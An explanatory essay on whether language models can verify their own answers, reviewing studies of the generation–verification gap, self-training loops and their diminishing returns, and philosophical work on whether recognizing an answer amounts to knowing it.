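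Another reason reasoning models gain little from checking themselves is that they already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96 percent of the Qwen3 family's outputs and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. Such phrases don't prove that any real checking took place, but the older families, which rarely used them, did gain more from a separate round of verification. This helps reconcile the study with that of Song and colleagues, who tested still older models and found that the larger ones gained relatively more from checking themselves. The Qwen models also gained less from verifying themselves after training in reasoning, although they solved far more problems and were more useful as verifiers for other families.

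Gains were larger on Sudoku, 3-SAT, school mathematics and AIME problems than on general knowledge, common sense, science questions and matrix multiplication. Lu and colleagues explain that judging an answer about the natural or social sciences takes the same knowledge as giving one. This doesn't fully hold for stored facts, because a model can recognize some facts that it cannot recall.

They also write, incorrectly, that there is no shortcut for checking a matrix product. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a random test. To check whether $A \times B$ equals $C$, one picks a random column $r$ of zeros and ones, multiplies $B$ by $r$, multiplies $A$ by the result, and compares this with $C$ times $r$. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so it passes all of twenty tests less than once in a million. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the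 schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while twenty tests take about 60 million steps. The small gain on this task may therefore have more to do with models checking by multiplying the matrices again than with the task itself, though the shortcut would save them little work on small matrices.

### Proofs by frontier models

Most of these tests only check whether a final answer is right. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether verifiers can judge each step of a proof. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time, wrote solutions to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. They marked 58 percent of the steps correct, counting a step as wrong if it lacked justification or depended on an earlier mistake.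 By this standard, only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

The three models then judged their own steps. On nearly every problem, a model judged more of its steps accurately than it had written correctly, and Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving. But a verifier that called every step correct would match the generator's score without checking anything, so only the margin above that score is evidence of an ability to verify.

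Some verifiers did little better than if they had approved every step. GPT-4.1's average scores on all three models' solutions imply that it accepted about 98 percent of the correct steps and 86 percent of the wrong ones. About 63 percent of its verdicts were right, 5 points more than if it had approved everything. GPT-5's scores imply that at least 85 percent of its verdicts were right, a margin of at least 27 points. Part of that margin was easy to get, because a verifier that finds one mistake can also reject all the steps that depend on it. When Pandit and colleagues asked only for the first mistake in each solution, GPT-5's balanced accuracy fell from 87 to 71 percent.

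The weaker verifiers' most common fault was leniency. In one solution, Gemini proved that an equation held at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without comment. Longer thinking helped considerably, especially for OpenAI's open models, but taking a majority vote among many quick verdicts did not. Pandit and colleagues point out that a verifier has to follow each step in order, so several hasty readings can't replace a careful one.

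Gemini was worse at finding mistakes in its own solutions than in the other models'. GPT-5 also missed Gemini's mistakes more often than its own or Claude's, so the reason may be that Gemini's mistakes were harder to spot, not that Gemini was biased in its own favour.

The gaps below come from tasks with definite right answers. Their sizes are comparable only where the measure is the same.

| Task | Generator and verifier | Source | Measure | Gap |
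|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (Natural Questions) | Qwen-2 72B, both roles | Song and colleagues, 2024 | Gain from filtering | +0.3 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1 8B, both roles | Song and colleagues, 2024 | Gain from filtering | +4.7 or −2.3 points, depending on the cutoff |
| 4×4 Sudoku | Qwen-2 7B, both roles | Song and colleagues, 2024 | Gain from filtering | −0.1 points |
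| 4×4 Sudoku | Qwen-2 72B, both roles | Song and colleagues, 2024 | Gain from filtering | +17.0 points |
| Mathematics, knowledge and reasoning | Qwen2.5-72B, checked by GPT-4o | Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | Gain from filtering | About +10 points at most |
| Steps of olympiad proofs | Three models, checked by GPT-4.1 | Pandit and colleagues, 2025 | Accuracy of verdicts minus share of correct steps | +5 points |
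| Steps of olympiad proofs | Three models, checked by GPT-5 | Pandit and colleagues, 2025 | Accuracy of verdicts minus share of correct steps | At least +27 points |
| Basketball scores from around 2013 | GPT 5.4, shown true and altered scores | Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Accuracy of verdicts, rescaled so that guessing scores 0, minus accuracy of answers | +18 points |

### Judging research proposals

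Some judgments have neither an answer key nor a procedure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, such as why a defence that does well on benchmarks fails against new attacks. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

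At first the researchers agreed 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent among judgments they were confident about after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. This figure measures agreement, since nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research.

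The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time, and the worst 41 percent. With so few pairs, luck alone could account for this range, since the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60 percent on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, because its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it thought for longer, and it rose by the same amount when the model scored each proposal separately. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

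Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised models' scores by 17 points.

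The researchers may also have judged less well than they could have. A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the schedule supports that figure. The commenter objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information for a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues had only one model write proposals and did not compare its writing with its judging, so their results cannot show whether models judge research ideas better than they produce them.

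Models do much better when they can try their ideas out. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed an experiment, a separate AI agent programmed and ran it, and the model used the results to plan the next one. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert to reach the same score, although the margin of error on this advantage was wide, from 1.15 to 4.4 times. The experiments served as the verifier, so the model could drop an idea that gave poor results even if it couldn't have judged the idea in advance.

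## Why checking one's own work soon stops helping

A model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, even unreliably, can supply its own training data. It answers a set of questions many times, keeps the answers it judges correct and trains on them. The new model then repeats the process. Developers would like this to continue indefinitely, because expert labels are expensive and people can't easily write them for problems beyond their own ability. But the first round brings most of the improvement, and after two or three rounds there is little further gain.

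### The loop and its bound

Song and colleagues begin with a model $f_0$ and a set of questions without answers. Round $t$ has four steps:

1. Sample $N$ answers to each question from the current model $f_t$.
2. Have the same model score every answer.
3. Keep the answers that score above a threshold, or give high-scoring answers more weight.
4. Train the model to make the kept answers more probable. The result is $f_{t+1}$, which goes back to step 1.

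Step 3 raises the accuracy of the answers by the generation–verification gap, and step 4 tries to produce a model as accurate as the filtered answers. If retraining loses at most $\varepsilon$ of that accuracy, then

$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \ge \text{gap}(f_t) - \varepsilon$$

With a gap of 4 points and a retraining error of 1 point, the model improves by at least 3 points. The bound covers a single round, so it does not determine how large the next gap will be.

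Song and colleagues ran the loop on four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using school mathematics problems and written yes-or-no verdicts. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. On the harder MATH problems it took about four rounds. When the smallest of these models judged answers in a single forward pass, the gap nearly vanished after one round. Meanwhile, pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. The models were more likely to succeed within a few attempts, but they had almost stopped producing the right answer to some questions.

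A simple calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose that retraining is perfect and the verdicts stay the same from round to round. If the verifier accepts answer $y$ with probability $a(y)$, each round multiplies the probability of $y$ by $a(y)$ and rescales, so after $t$ rounds

$$f_t(y \mid x) \propto f_0(y \mid x)\, a(y)^t$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20 percent of the time. The verifier accepts the right answer 80 percent of the time, one tempting wrong answer 90 percent of the time, and any other wrong answer 20 percent of the time.

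| Round | Right answer | Ordinary wrong answers | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| 1 | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| 2 | 54% | 12% | 34% |
| 3 | 57% | 3% | 40% |
| 4 | 55% | 1% | 44% |

Accuracy rises by 21, 13 and 3 points in the first three rounds, then starts to fall, and is below 10 percent by the twenty-fifth. The early rounds remove the errors the verifier can detect. The remaining errors are ones it accepts at least as often as the right answer, and over many rounds the answer it accepts most often ends up with all the probability.

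Song and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the verifier. When they filtered the 7-billion-parameter model's answers using the true solutions, pass@k no longer fell for large $k$. When they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the verifier, pass@k fell again, because a stronger verifier still accepts some wrong answers. Single-pass verdicts stop helping so soon because they push accuracy on individual questions towards 0 or 100 percent, which leaves later rounds little to filter.

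### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, developed a general theory of such loops. They call any process that shifts a model towards answers it already scores highly *sharpening*. A fully sharpened model gives the answer

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = \arg\max_y \; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x; \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model and $r_{\text{self}}$, the self-reward, is a score computed from that model alone. The score could be a verdict on the answer. In their theorems it is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes the answer.

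At a temperature near zero, a model takes the most probable token at each step, which can miss the most probable whole answer. Suppose the first token is A with a probability of 60 percent and B with 40 percent. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each full answer has a probability of 6 percent. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90 percent, so that full answer has a probability of 36 percent. The model starts with A and misses the more probable answer. Finding a model's most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, while computing the probability of a given answer is easy. So checking can be easier than finding even when the only verifier is the model's own probabilities.

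The simplest training method samples $N$ answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest self-reward and trains on it. This works if the model has enough coverage, meaning that it already places enough probability on high-scoring answers. If the best answer has a probability of one in a thousand, fifty samples miss it 95 percent of the time, and the model trains on a worse answer. Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough coverage, this method is optimal in a worst-case sense.

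Their other method uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a high self-reward and penalizes it for moving away from the original model. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

This amounts to lowering the sampling temperature for whole answers instead of single tokens. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio between two answers with probabilities of 30 and 10 percent rises from 3:1 to 9:1. A version of this method that deliberately explores unlikely answers can work without coverage, so low coverage does not always prevent self-training.

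All these guarantees are about reaching answers with a high self-reward, not correct answers, though some evidence suggests that high-reward answers tend to be correct. On MATH problems, the small model Phi-3.5-Mini gave correct solutions noticeably higher probabilities than wrong ones. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat taking the most probable token at each step. But when asked who makes the Volvo B58, Gemma gave the wrong answer "BMW" a probability of 76 percent, and sharpening on that score would make the wrong answer even more probable.

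### How the generator catches up with the verifier

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model how the gains shrink over time. They call the generator a solver and track two quantities. $U_s$ is the average uncertainty of the model's ordinary answers, meaning the negative logarithm of their probability. $U_v$ is the same average for answers that the model has picked from several samples. Lower values count as better, and the solver–verifier gap is $G = U_s - U_v$, a difference in uncertainty and not in accuracy. They assume that the gap drives both improvements:

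$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad \alpha > \beta \ge 0$$

$E$ grows with the gap. In the simplest case $E = kG$, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$G(t) = G(0)\, e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}, \qquad U_s(\infty) = U_s(0) - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\, G(0)$$

Suppose the generator starts at 10 and the verifier at 8, where lower is better, with $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 1$ and $k = 1/2$. The gap shrinks from 2 to 0.74 after one unit of time, 0.27 after two and 0.10 after three, and both quantities approach 7. The generator ends up better than the verifier's starting value of 8 because training improved the verifier too. If the verifier had stayed at 8, the generator would have stopped at 8. The full model has an extra constant that can leave a small final gap.

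For the small model Phi-4-mini, the gap did shrink at a rate almost linear in its size, and curves of this exponential form fitted the training results of several models. This is good evidence for the shape of the slowdown, but weaker evidence for its cause. The picked answer is the least uncertain of those that pass a score threshold, so $U_v$ is lower than $U_s$ almost by construction. A model that grows more certain of its mistakes would also count as improving. The formula also has the odd implication that if two models start with equally good verifiers and the same constants, the one with the worse generator finishes ahead. For example, if the verifier starts at 8 and the generator at 12 instead of 10, both approach 6. Real models with such different generators would presumably differ in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as well.

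### No new information, less computation

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about something else. The loop's training data comes from the model, the questions and random draws, so it contains no information about the right answers beyond what the model and the questions already held. How can training on it make the model better at answering?

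For example, the number 8,051 fully determines its prime factors, so writing "83 × 97" next to it adds no information in this sense, but it saves the next reader twenty-three trial divisions by primes. Similarly, if a model answers a question correctly once in twenty attempts and can recognize the right answer, a user needs about twenty samples and as many checks to get it. The self-improvement loop does this sampling and checking during training, and afterwards the model may give the answer at the first attempt. Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as extracting hidden knowledge in this way, which makes the gain computational rather than statistical. The saving can also carry over to questions outside the training set if they require similar steps.

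### Early studies of self-correction

A model can also revise an answer without retraining. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to fix its answer with no outside feedback. Models struggled to do this on reasoning tasks, and their answers sometimes got worse.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) compared GPT-4's criticism of its own answers with that of a reliable outside checker on three tasks: Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), colouring the points of a graph so that linked points differ, and planning a sequence of actions. GPT-4's performance fell sharply when it criticized its own answers and improved considerably when the outside checker judged them. The same model wrote the answers in both cases, so the difference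 came from GPT-4's poor verdicts. It judged badly even though a short program can check answers to any of these tasks exactly.

Both studies predate reasoning models, which have had training that rewards checking and revising as they go.

### Knights and knaves

A more recent test used puzzles in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but her statement would be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. Each additional person doubles the number of possible combinations of knights and knaves, from 4 for two people to 256 for eight.

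In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) trained three of Google's Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. Without access to the solutions, a model wrote 8 answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. The researchers labeled an answer right if at least a set share of the verdicts, usually 60 percent, approved it, and wrong if at least that share rejected it. They discarded the rest. The model then trained on pairs of one answer labeled right and one labeled wrong. In a variant, the model also criticized and rewrote its answer up to four times. For comparison, the researchers also trained the models using the true solutions instead of the verdicts.

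| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revision | True solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model hardly improved, and it got worse at three of the four approval thresholds tested. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs to solve about 30 percent of the puzzles before its verdicts do more good than harm. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, the 1-billion model accepted 16 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones, which is practically guessing. The 4-billion model was only a little better, accepting 26 correct and 21 wrong answers, yet it gained almost 10 points. After one round of training it accepted 31 correct and 9 wrong, so learning to solve the puzzles had also improved its judgment, as Sun and colleagues'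 equations assume. The 30 percent figure is not well supported, since no Gemma model fell between 8 and 31 percent. Qwen2.5-7B started at 17.3 percent and gained 2.1 points, which looks more like a gradual change than a threshold.

Two further rounds raised the 4-billion-parameter model from 40.7 to 43.3 and then 44.1 percent. The gains over the three rounds were 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points, each a little under a third of the one before. If this same exponential pattern continued, the model would level off at about 44.5 percent. These figures are somewhat favourable because they use the best threshold in each round. With the other three thresholds, the model scored 40.4 to 42.6 percent after the third round, below the 43.3 percent it had reached after the second.

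Over the same three rounds, pass@32 barely moved, from 78.0 to 78.8 percent. As sharpening predicts, the model solved many more puzzles at the first attempt but almost none that it couldn't already have solved in 32 attempts. Unlike in Song and colleagues' experiment, pass@k did not fall, perhaps because 32 attempts are too few to reveal a decline, or because the training method penalizes moving far from the original model.

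On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, three rounds raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 75.8 to 78.3 percent. The training problems for this test included proofs and open-ended science questions, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not reliably judge its answers to them. The model also had less to gain, because its pass@32 was 93.8 percent, 18 points above its single-attempt accuracy, compared with a gap of 47 points on the puzzles.

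#### Larger puzzles

On puzzles with six to eight people, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 10.3 to 19.7 percent after three rounds of self-training on smaller puzzles. The gains therefore carried over to larger puzzles, but accuracy stalled at around 20 percent. When one round using the model's own verdicts was followed by one using true solutions, accuracy reached 30.2 percent, so the model could learn more than it did from its own verdicts alone.

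In another experiment, the model trained first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five. When only the smaller puzzles had true solutions, it reached at most 48.0 percent on the whole test. When only the larger ones had them, it reached 53.3 percent, as much as with true solutions for both. The model's own verdicts were evidently good enough for the easy puzzles, and true solutions helped most on the hard ones, where its verdicts were worst.

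Sun and colleagues, who varied only the timing of a limited amount of outside help, concluded that it has about the same effect whenever it arrives. This seems to contradict Qi and colleagues, but they also changed which puzzles the help was for.

#### When revision helps

The 12-billion-parameter model with revision came within a point of the result from training with true solutions. Revision can do more than filtering because criticism may lead a model to an answer it would rarely have sampled otherwise. But the comparison slightly favors revision, since the training with true solutions had neither revision nor a second round. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.6 percent after one round with true solutions, and 53.2 percent when it first had a round with its own verdicts and then one with true solutions.

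Revision also spoils some correct answers. In a sample of 100 answers by the 4-billion model, one revision corrected 27 of the 41 wrong ones but ruined 12 of the 59 right ones. If a revision fixes a share $r$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $d$ of right ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

which is positive only while $p$ is below $r/(r+d)$. With this sample's rates, revision stops helping once the model is right about 76 percent of the time. A model that is usually right has few errors to fix and many right answers to lose, which may be part of the reason why self-correction made some models worse in 2023. For the 1-billion model, revision spoiled nearly as many answers as it fixed.

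These models are much smaller than today's leading systems, and revision worked better in larger models. Qi and colleagues leave open whether this trend continues. Their results don't rule out that a much stronger model or a cleverer procedure could close the remaining distance.

### What successful methods bring in from outside

The term self-improvement often covers more than a closed loop. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any repeated process that runs without continuous human supervision, even one that uses teacher models, separate verifiers or other tools. Several of these broader methods get past, or may get past, the limits of the closed loop, and each uses some input that the loop lacks.

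#### Other models

In Feng and colleagues' method, three small models answer in turn, and the outside input for each is what the others learned in training. The last answer serves as the reference. Each of the other models then trains on its own answer, more strongly if that answer does little to raise the model's probability of giving the reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points, depending on the set of mathematics problems, and the generation–verification gap shrank by 26 to 40 percent. Here too, the gains levelled off with repetition.

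It is less clear why the method works. Training on an answer makes a model more likely to produce it, so this weighting most strongly reinforces the answers that fit the reference least. The models take turns answering last, and the benefit may come mainly from that position, where a model trains on an answer it wrote after reading the others' work.

#### Expert grades and more checking

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes and checks mathematical proofs. Training alternated between the two roles. A better verifier gave the generator a better training signal, and the improved generator wrote proofs that were harder to check, which were then used to train the verifier further. The generator was also rewarded for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International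 Mathematical Olympiad problems.

Mathematicians graded an initial set of proofs to teach the verifier what counts as a good one. Later the system labelled harder proofs itself by spending more computation on checking them. This can work because a single real error invalidates a proof. If one reading finds a given error 30 percent of the time, sixteen independent readings find it more than 99 percent of the time. But more readings also produce more false alarms. If each reading wrongly objects to a sound proof 5 percent of the time, sixteen readings produce at least one false objection 56 percent of the time. DeepSeek therefore added meta-verification, a second check of whether the reported error is real. More checking yields better labels than the model's first verdict, but errors that every reading misses remain.

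#### Corrections from an expert

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a good verifier of single steps can turn a weak generator into a strong one. The proof assumes that whenever the steps so far are correct, the generator has at least probability $\alpha$ of writing a correct next step. A solution of $L$ steps may then have only an $\alpha^L$ chance of being correct. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and twenty steps, that is about one in a million. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the generator retries after a rejection, each step takes two attempts on average, so the whole solution takes about forty. Several generators can also share the work, as long as at least one of them can handle each step. When too many attempts at a step fail, the system answers "I don't know".

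In Balcan and colleagues' setup, the verifier has to learn from correct labels that come from outside the system. They assume an expert who can point out the first wrong step in an attempt. The expert must also reject true steps that don't lead to a solution, or the system could fill a solution with irrelevant facts. For problems with only a few correct solutions, a complete stored list of them can replace the expert.

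The number of corrections a verifier needs while learning depends on which errors it may make. Suppose that one of 1,024 candidate rules for judging steps is the right one. A verifier that follows the majority of the rules not yet ruled out needs at most ten corrections, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. A verifier that must never accept a wrong step can need as many as 1,023. Balcan and colleagues also prove that observing a perfect verifier is not always enough to learn from. A learning verifier that wrongly rejects a good step may lead the generator to make attempts that never occur under a perfect verifier, so the expert has to correct attempts made under the learning verifier's own verdicts.

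#### Many weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, which combines verifiers (reward models and language models acting as judges) and gives more weight to the accurate ones. It can estimate their accuracy with few labels, from how often they agree. Let $q_i$ be the probability that verifier $i$ is right, and let $s_i = 2q_i - 1$. When two verifiers make their errors independently, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals $s_i s_j$. Three verifiers give three such products, which determine all three accuracies if each verifier is better than chance. For example, if the pairs agree 74, 66 and 62 percent of the time, the accuracies are 90, 80 and 70 percent.

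Weaver's outside input comes from the training of its verifiers, much of it on human judgments. Its estimate of their accuracy also depends on their errors being independent. Verifiers that make the same mistakes agree often, so they look more accurate than they are. Lu and colleagues found that models that write similar solutions accept more of each other's mistakes.

Weaver's accuracy also levels off. For a generator with 8 billion parameters on college-level questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted curves that level off at about 84 percent for Weaver and 72 percent for a majority vote among the answers. On the harder MMLU-Pro, an unweighted combination of the verifiers levels off at 72 percent, compared with 69 for Weaver. The pass@k curve for the college-level questions approaches 99 percent, but this overstates how much a better verifier could recover,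 because a generator that guesses among four options will eventually pick the right one by chance.

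## Does recognizing an answer amount to knowing it?

Researchers who speak of a model's hidden knowledge, including Huang et al. and Gekhman et al., assume that a model can know an answer it fails to produce. Philosophers have debated whether the same is true of people, often using examples that readers can try on themselves.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, ask whether any English word ends in the letters MT. The puzzle takes some thought, although most readers can spell the answer, "dreamt". Elga and Rayo based it on an example with the word "deny" that Lawrence Powers discussed in *Knowledge by Deduction* (1978). They then imagine someone who is told that "dreamt" ends in MT before hearing the question. That person might well think "I knew that already". But if people had this information all along, it is strange that the puzzle takes any effort.

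The reaction suggests a simple argument that recognizing an answer amounts to knowing it:

1. If a person can tell, reliably and without help, that a proposed answer is right, the person already had that information.
2. If a person has information and can act on it, the person knows it.
3. So a person who can reliably recognize an answer knew it before seeing it.

Agreeing with the right answer is a way of acting on information, so anyone who recognizes "dreamt" seems to meet both conditions. People's feeling of having known something is only rough evidence that they knew it, because they tend to overestimate what they knew after hearing the answer. But a spelling test the day before would have confirmed that the person could spell "dreamt".

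### Stored answers and computed ones

Suppose someone who has never thought about the number 8,051 reads that it equals 83 × 97. They can verify this reliably and without help by multiplying. By the first premise, they already had the information. But hardly anyone in this position would say "I knew that already". Before reading the equation, they could multiply, but they did not have the factors.

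A person can recognize a correct answer by comparing it with something in memory or by working out on the spot that it is correct. Recognition shows that the person already had the information only when it comes from memory, so the first premise holds only in that case.

In the *Meno*, Plato tries to defend the premise for computed answers too. Parikh (2007) retells the story in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* Socrates asks a slave boy how long the sides of a square must be for its area to be twice that of a square with sides of two. The boy first says four, which gives an area of 16 instead of 8, and then three, which gives 9. Socrates suggests using the diagonal of the small square as the side of the new one, and the boy agrees that this works. Socrates concludes that the boy had the right notions in him from the start, and elsewhere in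 the dialogue he explains such cases by an immortal soul that has learned everything before. As Parikh points out, if the boy already had the belief, Socrates should not have needed to lead him through the deduction. The boy had also been confident of a wrong answer. He is more like the person who checks 83 × 97 than the one who remembers how to spell "dreamt".

There is no sharp line between the two ways of recognizing an answer, though. Most people have never noticed that "dreamt" ends in MT. When asked, they presumably read the last two letters off a stored spelling, which is itself a very short computation. Elga and Rayo can accept this, because they call information accessible if it is immediately available, however the person stores it. They borrow Parikh's comparison to a customer who wants a book quickly and may not care whether the seller has it in a warehouse or prints it on demand.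 By this standard, someone who can multiply instantly has access to the factors of 8,051 as soon as anyone proposes them. But it would be odd to say that this person knew the factors beforehand, because the same would then be true of millions of other products they had never thought about.

Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, gives an example in which "I knew it all along" sounds more natural. A whole number is divisible by three exactly when the sum of its digits is. Schwarz explained this to a ten-year-old daughter using a number with the digits $a$ and $b$:

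$$10a + b = 9a + (a + b)$$

Since $9a$ is always divisible by three, the number leaves the same remainder as $a + b$. According to Schwarz, the daughter already knew everything in the explanation, so she had lacked only access to the information. But knowing every step of an explanation is different from knowing where the steps lead. Someone who can multiply knows how to do every step of multiplying 83 by 97, yet still learns something from the result. Schwarz also says that people in such cases have not yet put their information into a form they can act on. If so, the second premise does not apply to them, and the argument fails at that premise instead.

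Contingent facts, meaning facts that could have been otherwise, can help distinguish stored answers from computed ones. Nobody can work out who lives in apartment 23-H by thinking about the number. If a person with no access to records reliably accepts the right name and rejects equally plausible ones, the name must come from memory. With arithmetic, both explanations are possible, since most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to calculate 83 × 97. Calculation usually takes longer for longer numbers, is harder without paper, and, unlike memory, works for products the person has never seen.

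### If everyone knows every necessary truth

One influential theory of belief does not allow for this distinction. It describes what a person believes by the possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, that the belief leaves open, and gaining information means ruling some of them out. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* illustrates this with the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of eight employees who draw straws for an unpleasant job. Herman draws the shortest, which reduces eight possibilities to one.

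The equation 83 × 97 = 8,051 is true in every possible world, so it rules out no possibilities. In this theory it has the same content as 2 + 2 = 4, and anyone who believes one believes the other. The theory also implies that people believe everything that follows from what they believe, however long the proof, which philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience. The theory makes the first premise true of factoring, but only because it implies that everyone already has the information, including people who cannot multiply. Under the data-processing inequality, the factors are likewise information that the number already contains.

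*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) illustrates the problem with ignoring the difference. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson learns that the solution is on a note within easy reach. He should obviously look. But standard decision theory treats him as certain of every logical truth, so it implies that reading the note would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

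Robert Stalnaker, who defended the possible-worlds theory, replied that people who seem not to know a necessary truth are missing a contingent fact about words or symbols. In the case of 8,051, the missing fact would be that "83 × 97" and "8,051" stand for the same number. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) explains an objection that Powers, Saul Kripke and Hartry Field all raised in some version. The missing fact follows from what the symbols mean and which rules preserve truth, so under the theory, someone who knows those things already believes it. Stalnaker therefore added that a person's beliefs can be divided into fragments, each of which guides action in different situations. A person can then miss what follows from two beliefs together if the beliefs are in different fragments.

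### Information for one purpose and not another

Elga and Rayo use this idea to describe what a person can do with information. They begin with the telephone books of the early 1980s, which listed numbers by name. Computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which were ordered by number, because they wanted to know who would answer before they called a number. An ordinary phone book contained the same information, but finding the name for a number meant reading hundreds of pages.

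Human memory can work in only one direction too. Elga and Rayo's example is Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he groans, says that he knows this, and cannot answer. An access table records what is available to him in each situation, which Elga and Rayo call an elicitation condition:

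| Elicitation condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| Someone gives a name and asks for the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives an apartment and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

A plain statement of what Jack believes cannot replace the table. If he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he does not believe it, he should be able to answer neither. The table is still needed if we say that Jack has a memory that becomes a belief only when he recalls it, because we would have to specify which questions make him recall it, and the table already lists them.

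The second premise, that people know whatever information they have and can act on, now seems incomplete because whether they can act on it depends on the situation. Jack can deliver a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden, but he cannot greet her by name through her door. Some people can also act on information that hardly anyone would say they know. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with visual agnosia, an inability to recognize things by sight, who could not say how a slot was tilted or hold a card at the same angle. But when asked to put the card through the slot, she turned it correctly at once. Similarly, cyclists usually begin a right turn by steering left, but most say the opposite when they explain how to ride.

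The simplest repair is to say that a person believes something if the information is available in at least one situation. By that rule, recognizing a stored answer would always be enough for belief. According to Elga and Rayo, David Lewis tentatively accepted a similar rule for knowledge, but they reject the rule for belief. Their example of a confused witness suggests why. The witness confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces in line-ups, but confidently describes a fat, beardless face to a sketch artist. The rule implies that the witness believes both descriptions. It also fails for someone stuck on the MT puzzle. Elga and Rayo represent that person's state of mind, before "dreamt" occurs to them, by a low probability that the word has its actual spelling, which entails a high probability that it does not. The rule would therefore have the absurd result that the person is confident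 that "dreamt" is not spelled D-R-E-A-M-T.

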